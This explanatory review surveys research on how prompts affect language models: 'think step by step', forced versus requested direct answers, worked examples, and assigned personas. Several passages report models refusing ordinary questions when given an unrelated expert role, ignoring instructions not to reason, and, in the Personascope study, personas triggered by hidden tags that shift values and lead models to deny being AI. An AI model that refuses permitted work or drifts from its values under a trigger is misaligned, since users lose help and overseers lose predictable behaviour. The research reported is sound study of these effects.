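Wang and colleagues found that RL raised accuracy mostly by making good openings more likely, rather than by improving what follows a given opening. In their RL runs, the probability of the effective opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. The base and RL models differed most in their first two tokens, and after that they made similar predictions when given the same preceding text. When the Olmo base model continued an opening written by the RL model, it reached about the RL model's accuracy.

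A made-up example shows why this would reduce the effect of an instruction. Suppose a good opening raises accuracy by 40 points, and "think step by step" always raises the probability of a good opening to 0.9. In a model that starts at 0.14, the instruction adds 0.76 × 40, or about 30 points. In one that starts at 0.65, it adds 0.25 × 40, or 10 points. The second model would look much less sensitive to the instruction, even though both models produce good openings equally often when given it. Wang and colleagues did not test this directly, since they never compared how much the instruction helps before and after RL.

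The researchers also tested why the cues work. In Olmo's training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for one stage of training and ran that stage again. When its reply started with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited data.

They then did the same to the instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose". Afterward, the prompt "Think duck duck goose" raised accuracy from 6% to 17%, while "Think step by step" went from 12% to 15%. All these scores are low because the retrained models were trained on only a tenth of the usual data for that stage. The instruction therefore seems to work at least partly as a signal that the model has learned to associate with reasoning, whatever its words mean. But the experiment was small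 and tested only one instruction, and both versions kept the word "Think".

These results may not apply to every reasoning model. Wang and colleagues applied RL directly to base models, while commercial developers usually train in several stages, which may add abilities that no opening could bring out. They also found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. The models in their data experiments had seen many synthetic reasoning traces with similar openings, so the cues may be unusually strong for those models.

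### Requested and forced direct answers

Any claim about how much the instruction helps depends on comparing a model's accuracy when it reasons step by step with its accuracy when it answers directly. However, the model may not answer directly in the second case.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, went through 20 published comparisons and found that only four had prevented the model from reasoning in the direct condition. The other 16 asked for the answer alone, gave examples with bare answers, or simply posed the question. The researchers then measured what difference this makes. They ran 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, with any thinking mode switched off, in three conditions:

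- **Chain-of-thought:** the prompt included "Let's think step by step."
- **Requested answer:** the prompt asked for only the final answer, without working.
- **Forced answer:** the researchers wrote the opening of the answer box themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

On average, the models' answers exceeded 16 tokens 43% of the time in each of two mathematics tests and 32% of the time in a test of logic and language. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on the grade-school problems. Even when the prompt said not to show working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time. A language model that read a sample of the long mathematical answers found a real step toward the solution in 63 to 68% of them. The rest mostly restated the question or added other filler.

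On competition problems, models that reasoned despite being told not to got about 70% of the benefit of reasoning. When a model gave a long requested answer, it was right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers on the same problems.

This reduces the measured gain in a predictable way. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers do as well as chain-of-thought and short ones do as well as forced answers, its accuracy with requested answers is

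R = w · C + (1 − w) · F

and the gain over requested answers is therefore

C − R = (1 − w) · (C − F)

Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate of the 36 models in the full study. Its requested answers were long on 79% of the competition problems. Its gain from chain-of-thought over forced answers was 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a gain over requested answers of 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, compared with an actual gain of 2.7 points.

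A model can also appear insensitive to the prompt solely because of how the comparison is set up. If w is 1, the formula gives a measured gain of zero, even for a model that could not solve a single problem without writing out its reasoning. A reasoning model with thinking switched on is effectively in this position, because its "direct" condition already includes the reasoning that the step-by-step condition was supposed to add.

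For a user deciding whether to type "think step by step", the 2.7-point difference is the relevant one, because it measures how much accuracy changes when the request changes. The 16.0-point difference is closer to what the written reasoning contributes, though it isn't an exact measure, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disrupt it in other ways. The 2.7-point difference is small partly because the model ignores an instruction, so it isn't evidence that the model's answer doesn't depend on its reasoning. The model's accuracy is robust because the model is not very steerable, in the sense defined earlier.

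The choice of comparison also affects conclusions about which models respond to prompts. In about one in five pairs of models, changing the comparison reversed which model gained more from chain-of-thought. On the grade-school problems, Ariel and colleagues found that more accurate models gained less from chain-of-thought when the baseline was requested answers, but more when it was forced answers. A finding that stronger models no longer need the instruction may therefore reflect how often those models reason in the control condition. Ariel and colleagues name the Wharton report as one that bases its claim on requested answers.

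They also tried several wordings of the request for a final answer, which changed how often the models reasoned. In every model where the share of responses with reasoning changed by at least 20 points, accuracy rose when that share rose. When the models were forced to answer without working, their average accuracy on the grade-school problems stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings. The wording therefore affected accuracy mainly by changing whether the models wrote any working.

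The formula didn't help on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, because many correct answers are long names and chain-of-thought added little there. All 29 models in the main panel are fairly small. Six larger models gave similar results, but they were too few to show a trend with size.

### Telling a model not to reason

Lei, Lin and colleagues (*Thinking Inertia*, 2026) looked more closely at what happens when a prompt tells a model to stop reasoning. They tested six models (three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in six modes.

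The first mode left thinking on, and the second turned it off. The third kept it off but added "Think step by step." The other three kept it off and pushed toward a bare answer. One allowed a short lead-in without explanation, the next told the model to answer "directly without any reasoning", and the last wrote "The answer is" and the opening of the answer box on the model's behalf. Only four of the six modes therefore suppress thinking. (Gemini 3 Flash could only go down to "minimal" thinking, so it was never fully off.)

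A second language model, which was not given the mode, classified whether the text around the answer contained an actual step of inference. Five human annotators agreed with its classifications 98.8% of the time on a sample of 600 replies.

| | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with visible reasoning, thinking off | 5.2% | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| Replies with visible reasoning, told not to reason | 0.1% | 5.4% | 62.0% |
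| Accuracy of four models, thinking off | 83.9% | 77.7% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy of four models, told not to reason | 83.9% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy of four models, answer started for them | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.8% |

The accuracy rows cover the three Qwen models and DeepSeek, the only ones that Lei and colleagues tested in every mode.

Turning thinking off did almost nothing to stop visible reasoning on the open-ended questions, which came from two sets of mathematics problems. The models reasoned in the reply instead. The explicit instruction worked well for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but failed on most open-ended ones. Where it had an effect, accuracy fell, by about 15 points on average in the five models whose thinking could be turned off completely.

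The last row probably exaggerates what a model loses without reasoning, because Lei and colleagues scored only the first boxed answer, and some models reasoned after writing it and then corrected themselves.

To test whether the mathematics problems were just harder, the researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and gave them to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The model reasoned visibly in 36.9% of replies when asked whether a proposed answer was right, 87.0% when given the original answer options, and 90.1% when given no options. The form of the question therefore matters even when the underlying problem is the same, perhaps because checking a given number takes less work than finding one.

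These results suggest that the Wharton figures for non-reasoning models are fairly reliable. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, and models without a thinking phase mostly comply when asked to give only the answer to such questions. The gains of 4 to 14 points are therefore less likely to be badly understated than gains on open-ended mathematics. The results don't offer the same support for the figures for the three reasoning models, because those models could give only the answer in the reply after hidden thinking.

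The third mode tests the prediction above. With thinking off, "Think step by step" often restored visible reasoning to nearly its level with thinking on, including on many yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4 was the main exception and kept answering yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions without showing any reasoning. So the instruction could still change how most of the models behaved, but it was redundant while the thinking mode was on.

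### What developers advise

OpenAI's advice for its 2025 reasoning models agrees with the Wharton results. In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI tells users of models such as o3 and o4-mini to avoid chain-of-thought prompts. It says that because these models reason internally, instructions like "think step by step" are unnecessary and can sometimes hinder performance. In the Wharton experiment, the two OpenAI models improved slightly, while Google's got worse. But a three-point gain doesn't justify up to 80% more waiting, so "unnecessary" is a fair description.

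OpenAI's later guides say little about "think step by step" and warn instead about over-planning. *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, recommends stating the goal, the constraints and the output format without prescribing every intermediate step. *Using GPT-6* does not mention the phrase in its prompting advice, which covers matters such as when the model should ask for approval and how much it should test its code.

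Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* takes a similar view but recommends asking for step-by-step reasoning as a fallback when thinking is off, the setting in which *Thinking Inertia* found that the instruction still had an effect. OpenAI similarly said that targeted prompts could push GPT-5.1 toward more careful reasoning even with its reasoning mode set to "none", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*.

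Anthropic also says that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a detailed plan written by hand. This doesn't contradict what OpenAI says, because Anthropic doesn't compare "think thoroughly" with giving no instruction.

Anthropic reports that its newest models show the same resistance to instructions that Lei and colleagues measured, but in their hidden thinking. At medium effort or above, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking in the company's tests. Effort is a setting outside the prompt, and Anthropic advises users to lower it instead. For other models, it says prompts can change how often they think. Anthropic's guide gives no figures for either claim, but the company has little reason to invent a limitation of its own flagship model.

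Users can no longer cleanly compare how the most capable models perform with and without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off, and thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Ariel and colleagues note that Google's documentation describes the same restriction for its flagship model. Beginning with its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic has also stopped letting users write the start of a reply, which rules out forced answers of the kind that Ariel and colleagues used. These models will almost inevitably gain little from "think step by step", so a small gain is weak evidence of how much they depend on their reasoning.

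It also doesn't show how they respond to other instructions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models and is more sensitive to instructions in files it reads while working. The company strongly recommends checking these files, because unclear or conflicting guidance in one can make the model stop work early.

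## Do worked examples help or harm reasoning models?

After 2022, researchers routinely included worked examples with written-out reasoning in the prompts they used to test language models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on its reasoning model R1, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek recommends leaving out examples, describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. It lists sensitivity to prompts among R1's limitations and says that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance".

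The warning includes no figures or details about which tasks or kinds of examples caused trouble. The main results table labels one test, the reading-comprehension set DROP, as three-shot, but includes no zero-shot score for comparison. Several research groups have since tested the claim, and their results seem to conflict.

### Long examples from a stronger model

One possible explanation is that the usual examples are too simple. People wrote them for weaker models, and a four-line solution might hold back a model that can write a better one. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, therefore used examples written by R1. For each test question, they searched a collection of 114,000 problems with full reasoning traces and put up to three of the most similar ones in the prompt.

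They tested three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Every model did worse with examples, and accuracy fell further with more examples. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1–5% and three lowered it by 4–8%.

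The length of the examples might explain part of this. The average AIME example contained about 6,100 tokens of thinking and 750 of written answer, so three took up more than 20,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues capped the context, which holds both the prompt and the reply, at about 32,000 tokens. That left fewer than 12,000 for the model's own work, and some replies may have hit the limit. An unfamiliar style can't explain the result, because the two R1-distilled models had learned from the same kind of reasoning as the examples contained.

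But one example left about 25,000 tokens, and accuracy still fell. The GPQA examples were also only half as long, so lack of space is a poor explanation for the falls on GPQA. A longer prompt could still do harm in other ways, such as by making the question harder to pick out. To test this, the researchers would have needed a condition with equally long but unrelated examples, but their main comparison was only with no examples.

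### Copying, and failing to transfer a method

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations, which they illustrate with individual cases. One is that the model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies steps from it. The other is that the model fails to carry over a useful method.

A seating problem shows a model failing to transfer a method from an example. The task is to count the sets of chairs that eight people can choose from sixteen in a row so that nobody sits next to two other people. In the prompt's example, certain neighbours could not be together, and the solution listed every forbidden pair (A–B, B–C and so on). The same method works here if one lists forbidden *triples* of chairs, since the rule allows two people side by side but not three in a row. The model skipped the listing and assumed that no two people could sit together.

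That mistake changes the answer. The eight empty chairs create nine gaps, counting the two ends, and each gap can hold up to two people, so there are 2,907 ways to place eight people. If no two people may sit together, each gap can hold at most one person, and there are only nine ways.

The main case of copying is less convincing. The target problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. In the example, the same digits form two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible, and the solution splits the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a misapplied shortcut. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The sums total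 36, so they must differ by 0 or 22, and a difference of 22 would require four different digits that add up to 7, which is impossible.

According to Wang and colleagues, the real error was ignoring the other conditions, such as the requirement that the last digit be even. Ignoring that requirement would double the count from 2,304 to 4,608. The example may well have distracted the model from it, but a model can also forget a condition when the prompt contains no example. Wang and colleagues don't report how often either kind of failure occurred, so it is hard to say how much of the lost accuracy these two explanations account for.

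### Taking the example away before the answer

Examples could affect a model's thinking, the step from thinking to answer, or both. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues let the model think with one example in the prompt, stopped it at the end of its thinking, deleted the example, and had it answer from only the question and its thinking.

They ran this test on Qwen3-1.7B and the 7B distilled model. Both scored higher than when the example stayed in the prompt, so the example had directly hurt the final step. But both still scored lower than with no example. The remaining loss must have come through the thinking, which the models wrote with the example in the prompt.

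Their remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), also keeps the example out of the model's thinking. The model first compares the example question with the new one, without solving either. Next, it reads the example's solution and notes methods that might transfer. It then solves the new question using those notes, but without the example's reasoning. A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model suggests a correction, checks it and revises its reasoning.

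The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2025. In the voting columns, the model answers each problem several times without examples, and the most common answer counts as its final answer.

| Model | No examples | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-distilled 14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

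Both versions beat a single attempt without examples. (The paper's introduction gives a gain of 12.0 points for the 7B model with I2S+, but its table gives 9.3.) I2S+ raised scores on GPQA Diamond by 3.4 to 3.9 points.

Much of this improvement probably comes from the extra computation. Wang and colleagues compared I2S with a vote of three because both methods show the model the question three times. I2S won by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. I2S+ lost narrowly to a vote of 32 on AIME and roughly tied with it on GPQA. The 14B model scored 56.7% on AIME when it criticised and revised its own answer without an example, which was higher than its score with I2S. I2S does stop examples from doing harm, but the evidence that it makes them very helpful is weak.

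The method also helped GPT-4.1, which has no thinking phase, far more than it helped the reasoning model o1-mini. On AIME, GPT-4.1 rose 14 points, from 34% to 48%, while o1-mini rose 2.7 points. This fits the same explanation, since a model that doesn't think at length by default has more to gain from being made to write out its work in several stages.

### A study in which examples helped

Six months earlier, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, had reported nearly the opposite. They gave models distilled from R1 short textbook solutions as examples, and accuracy rose on most of six mathematics tests. These are their results for AIME 2024, in percent:

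| Examples in the prompt | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| One | 13 | 23 | 37 | 57 |
| Three | 10 | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Five | 7 | 20 | 33 | 43 |

Ge and colleagues recommend using one example, but its advantage over five is small. The 32B model scores 13 points higher with one example than with five, and since each problem is worth 3.3 points, that is a difference of four problems.

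They attribute the gains to less overthinking. They counted reflections, meaning phrases such as "Wait" that introduce a check or a change of mind. The 32B model averaged 414 reflections per AIME problem without examples and 2.6 with five. Reflections fell by nearly 90% in the 1.5B and 14B models.

Their own figures count against this explanation. In the 32B model, the instruction "Let's think step by step" reduced reflections almost as much as the examples did, from 414 to about 8, but accuracy rose only from 10% to 13%. In the 7B model, the instruction reduced reflections to 6 and the examples to 168, yet accuracy stayed at 6.7% with the instruction and rose to 20% with five examples. If excessive reflection had been the main problem, the instruction should have helped at least as much as the examples.

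More likely, something was wrong with the runs without examples. In those runs, the 7B model scored 6.7% on AIME 2024, while Wang and colleagues measured 42% for the same model on AIME 2025. Even its best score with examples, 23%, is well below that.

| | Wang and colleagues | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | R1's full reasoning on similar problems | Textbook solutions of a few sentences |
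| Choice of each token | Partly random (temperature 0.5) | Always the most probable |
| 7B model on AIME without examples | 42% | 7% |
| Effect of one example on AIME | Accuracy fell in all five models | Accuracy rose in all four models |

Two details of the method could account for the low scores. Ge and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which can trap a model in a loop, and hundreds of reflections on one problem look much like one. They also gave most of the models each problem with only the labels "Question" and "Answer". On the MATH test, many replies to this prompt contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking. The models seem to have hardly thought at some times and been unable to stop at others, so the examples may have helped by bringing them closer to normal behaviour.

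A model with a better baseline supports this reading. For the 8B version, which DeepSeek built on Llama instead of Qwen, Ge and colleagues used the conversational labels "User" and "Assistant". Without examples, it scored 37% on AIME 2024, far above the 32B model. Five examples lowered its score to 23%, and on another competition, AMC 2023, they lowered it from 62.5% to 50%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the drops amount to four and five problems and the underlying model differs as well as the labels, but it matches what Wang and colleagues found.

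On the easier tests, Ge and colleagues also limited replies to 2,048 tokens. A model that thinks at length could hit that limit before answering. Examples with short solutions would then raise its score just by shortening its replies. With five examples, correct replies to MATH did cluster around 100 tokens of thinking.

The two studies don't really conflict, because a long example can distract a model that already reasons normally, while even a short one can help a great deal when the prompt fails to elicit normal reasoning. Testing the same models with long and short examples, under both ways of presenting the problem, would show whether example length matters too.

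### Examples that mostly teach the answer format

Non-reasoning models have also stopped benefiting much from worked examples, at least in mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and to mark its final answer with a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

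A scoring error initially made examples appear to help on GSM8K. The usual software took the last number in a reply as the answer. If a model wrote that the farmer earns a boxed 18 dollars by selling 9 eggs, the software would extract 9 and mark the answer wrong. Models that had seen examples tended to end with "So the answer is 18", which the software scored correctly. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to extract the boxed answer, the zero-shot scores (those without examples) rose above all the others.

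Under the same faulty scoring, examples with the question and working replaced by "xxx" still raised scores if they kept the phrase "So the answer is". Removing that phrase too returned accuracy to its zero-shot level, so the benefit had come largely from showing the models how to end a reply.

With the scoring fixed, better examples made little difference. Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing them, including picking the most complex or the most varied, and the results were mostly equal to or worse than zero-shot. Examples written by R1 or the large model Qwen2.5-Max did better than the traditional ones, but only occasionally beat zero-shot. Older and very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still gained from examples, probably because they couldn't reliably produce the intermediate steps on their own.

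Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. Their best evidence is that scrambling the examples' words, or replacing half of them with "XXX", usually did little harm. Their maps of the model's attention, which indicate how heavily each token draws on earlier ones, also show little attention to the examples. This is weaker evidence, because a small amount of attention can still change an answer.

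Another of their results shows that it is too strong to say models "ignore" examples. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the errors were on the same questions. Adding the examples therefore fixed 92 answers and broke 91 others. About 14% of the questions changed between right and wrong, although the total number of correct answers rose by only one. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the model always chose the most probable token. Cheng and colleagues regard the changes as an unavoidable side effect of changing the prompt, and they may be no more than that. Counting how many answers change when the examples are scrambled would show whether the content of the examples matters.

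### Base models copy the length of the reasoning

Base models depend more heavily on examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report for an 80-billion-parameter base model that Yandex released in November 2026, describes how examples affected the scores of this and other open base models. On MATH-500, longer reasoning in the examples generally raised accuracy, although some models gained more than others.

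One would expect this from a model that continues text in the style it has been given. If the examples contain long reasoning, the model also reasons at length, which makes it more likely to solve a competition problem. But the Yandex team found that on harder problems, examples can restrict how long the model reasons, so for those tests it gave no examples and left the length of its reasoning to the model.

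The report includes LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, both ways. The table shows the percentage of problems that each base model solved in a single attempt.

| Base model | One worked example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |

The three models are nearly tied with an example and 26 points apart without one. Yandex also used different sampling settings in the two columns, so the example is not the only thing that changed. Still, no single setting applied to all three models can be said to help or harm base models in general. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base solved 38.1% with an example, but its scores on the zero-shot reasoning tests stayed close to zero in every setting Yandex tried.

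Without examples, a base model has to start reasoning at length on its own. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, discussed in the previous section, a single opening word can be enough to trigger this. Models trained on plenty of long reasoning may often produce such an opening without an example, while others need one. Yandex's model may have done so well without examples because its final stage of training was on reasoning and tool use.

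### When examples carry information the model lacks

In most of these experiments, the examples did not affect which answer was correct, since a competition problem has the same answer whatever else is in the prompt. But in many practical tasks, the right answer depends on a convention that examples can show. For instance, what counts as offensive language depends partly on who labelled the data.

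*AraReasoner* (Hasanaath, Alansari et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on fifteen varied Arabic-language tasks with zero, three or five examples. With three examples, R1 improved on thirteen of the fifteen tasks. Its average F1 score on eight classification tasks rose from 74.1 to 78.6, and o4-mini's rose from 70.9 to 74.9. DeepSeek's warning that examples consistently degrade R1's performance is therefore too broad.

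With five examples, R1's classification average fell back to 74.2, mainly because its score for detecting offensive language dropped from 88.7 to 59.8. Hasanaath and colleagues suggest that extra examples may introduce conflicting patterns. An unlucky choice of examples could also explain a 29-point drop on a single task.

Five examples improved R1's part-of-speech tagging but conveyed only a small part of what it needed. The task is to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, using the dataset's own tags. R1 scored 5.3 without examples and 24.1 with five. A much smaller model that Hasanaath and colleagues trained on the task reached 96, so the tags were learnable. The paper reports only scores without examples for its non-reasoning models, so we can't tell whether examples helped them more or less than R1.

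*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) does make that comparison, with up to 128 worked examples in the prompt. On mathematics problems, the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B improved steadily as the number of examples grew, while Llama 3.3, a non-reasoning model, got worse. The Qwen3 family also improved almost continuously, which is hard to reconcile with the declines that Wang and colleagues saw in Qwen3 models after only one to three examples. The two studies used different examples, and a model may learn a method from many problems of one type that it wouldn't learn from a single retrieved problem.

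The study's explanation is that thinking lets a model make use of the examples. In support, it reports that with 128 examples in the prompt, turning thinking off lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models in geometry and number theory. But turning thinking off would probably lower scores in mathematics with no examples at all. The relevant quantity is the difference between two gains:

(accuracy with examples − accuracy without)ₜₕᵢₙₖᵢₙg ₒₙ − (accuracy with examples − accuracy without)ₜₕᵢₙₖᵢₙg ₒff

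If this is positive, thinking increases what the model gets from examples. Comparing only the two scores with examples can't establish that.

Tests with images suggest that thinking makes little difference. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that examples greatly improved models' answers about altered pictures that contradict what a model would expect from its training, such as an object in the wrong colour. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL did about as well as the ordinary version at both sizes tested. With Gemma 4, turning thinking on helped the small model but did not consistently help the large one. The thinking models had only 1,024 tokens for thinking, so longer thinking might have a different effect.

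Examples can also harm non-reasoning models. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) found large falls in accuracy in several small vision-language models, including Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaVA-1.6. In three of them, the first example caused 86–100% of the total drop. Prompt length was not the cause, because a prompt with one example is not especially long. Two other small models lost almost no accuracy at first, then declined gradually as longer prompts led them to produce more malformed replies. The reasoning models in Wang and colleagues' study fall between these patterns. They lost clearly after one example and lost more with further examples, so distraction and length may both have played a part.

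None of these studies includes a current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Gemma 4 26B, a recent open model, did better with examples than without on one of Manik and Wang's tests. DeepSeek's 2025 advice needs checking before anyone applies it to new models.

### Being hurt by examples is a form of sensitivity

The drop in accuracy from few-shot prompting shows that prompts do affect reasoning models, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of the opposite. A model unaffected by its examples would score the same with and without them. DeepSeek itself described the problem as excessive sensitivity.

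The ratio of lowest to highest accuracy, introduced earlier for personas, also shows this. For the 32B distilled model of Ge and colleagues, accuracy on AIME 2024 ranged from 10% to 57% as the number of examples went from zero to five, a ratio of 0.18. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, with no examples and with eight, the ratio is 0.999. The first ratio is low largely because of a poor baseline, and the second comes from an easier test, but the comparison still gives no reason to call the reasoning model less sensitive.

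An experimenter could test whether a model is sensitive to examples by running each question several times with real examples, with the same examples scrambled, and with none. If the answers differed no more often between conditions than between repeats of the same condition, the examples would have had no detectable effect. If scrambled examples changed the answers as much as real ones did, the model would be reacting to the extra text rather than its content.

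Even then, the result would apply only to examples that the model didn't need. Whether it can follow examples that it does need is a question of steerability. Testing that requires examples with a pattern that differs from the model's usual behavior, such as an unfamiliar set of labels, a persona or one person's opinions. R1's scores on the Arabic tasks show that a model can learn from examples elsewhere even if they hurt its performance in mathematics.

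## How far do assigned personas change a model's behaviour?

Assigning a persona often means asking a model to do something it would not do by default, so it tests steerability more directly than most worked examples do. A persona can change a model's accuracy on questions, its style and stated identity, and the choices it makes when values are involved. The same model can change a lot in one of these respects and hardly at all in another.

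### Accuracy

Many users start prompts with a line such as "You are a world-class physicist", and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all recommended assigning roles. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from the same Wharton group as the "think step by step" study, tested whether this raises accuracy. Six models answered the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, each 25 times per prompt. Three were reasoning models (o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three were not (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

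On GPQA, no expert persona reliably helped any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. On the other questions, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, for example by 8.9 points with an engineering expert persona. The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of expert personas, because the system prompt already described the models as "a very intelligent assistant".

Ignorant personas had clearer effects. Telling the model it was a toddler who firmly believes the moon is made of cheese lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Even the reasoning model o4-mini did worse on GPQA as a toddler, a young child and a layperson. The models may simply have been playing the role faithfully, which Oh and colleagues measure separately from accuracy.

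Gemini 2.5 Flash took some roles very literally. When Basil and colleagues made it an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.6 out of 25 attempts, usually because the role lacked the relevant expertise. If refusals count as wrong answers, its average accuracy could be at most 58%, even if all its other answers were correct.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, compared instruction-tuned models with two models distilled from R1. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, expert personas lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with the longest. They also used MT-Bench, in which a language model scores answers to open-ended tasks in eight categories. On this test, the distilled models improved at reasoning, coding and science with every persona, and an expert in the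 task's field did no better than a random persona. Most personas lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's overall score, but an expert in the task's field generally did better than a random persona.

Adding a persona therefore affected the distilled models, but its content hardly mattered. Hu and colleagues think that any long, structured prompt triggers the kind of reasoning these models learned to imitate. Ge and colleagues similarly found that distilled models improved with almost any examples. Testing the models with irrelevant text of the same length would be a useful control. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so a few unusual replies could shift a category's score.

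### Personas without prompts

One analysis seems to show that reasoning becomes resistant to personas as models grow. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave instruction-tuned models high or low levels of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and openness. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects were large at every size on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as word limits. On GSM8K and BBH, which test multi-step reasoning, the effects peaked at 7 billion parameters and almost disappeared at 14 billion.

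However, Chen and colleagues did not use prompts to apply the personas. They found neurons that were more active in text showing a given trait, then changed the activity of those neurons while the model ran:

h′ = h + α · h_ref

Here h is a neuron's normal activation, h_ref is a reference activation, and α sets the strength of the change. They also suppressed the neurons associated with the opposite trait. Changing activations directly bypasses the prompt, so it can't show how strongly a model responds to a written persona. The study included no reasoning models, and the drop at 14 billion parameters comes from a single model.

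The traits may explain only part of the effects. In models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings raised average IFEval accuracy by 10.9 to 15.1 points and lowered accuracy on BBH. If high and low extraversion both shift a score in the same direction, much of that shift probably comes from interfering with the neurons, regardless of the trait.

Written personas have the opposite effect on instruction-following. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real requests in which users had assigned a role, and ran each with and without the role. Both versions contained the same checkable rules, such as replying in exactly eight sentences. The role lowered compliance with the rules by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. A program checked compliance, so a biased judge can't explain the drop, and neither can the length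 of the replies.

The roles made some models' answers more expert. For example, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about detecting sepsis changed the reply from a generic procedure to specific statistical methods and warnings about patients with brain injuries. On a five-point scale of expert depth, the four Qwen3.5 models gained almost a point on average and GPT-5.4 gained 0.4, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Claude's compliance with the rules still fell by 17 points, so a persona can have little effect on a model by one measure and a clear effect by another.

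### Identity and value drift

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, measured a persona's effect on identity separately from its effect on values. They used four personas: Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and, as a harmless control, Marie Curie. They induced them in four ways:

- a two-sentence system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation
- biographical questions and answers in the context, written as if the character had replied
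- fine-tuning on such biographical facts
- fine-tuning that ties the persona to a pair of tags, so that it appears only when the prompt contains them

Only the system prompt and the biographical examples count as prompt conditioning.

Each combination of model, persona and method went through 30 test items, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. *Persona-adoption depth* combines five measures of identity, including whether the model says it is the character, denies being an AI, and stays in character under pressure. *Value drift* combines six measures, five of which concern refusals of harmful requests and scores on alignment tests. Both run from 0 to 1. These are the results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort:

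| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
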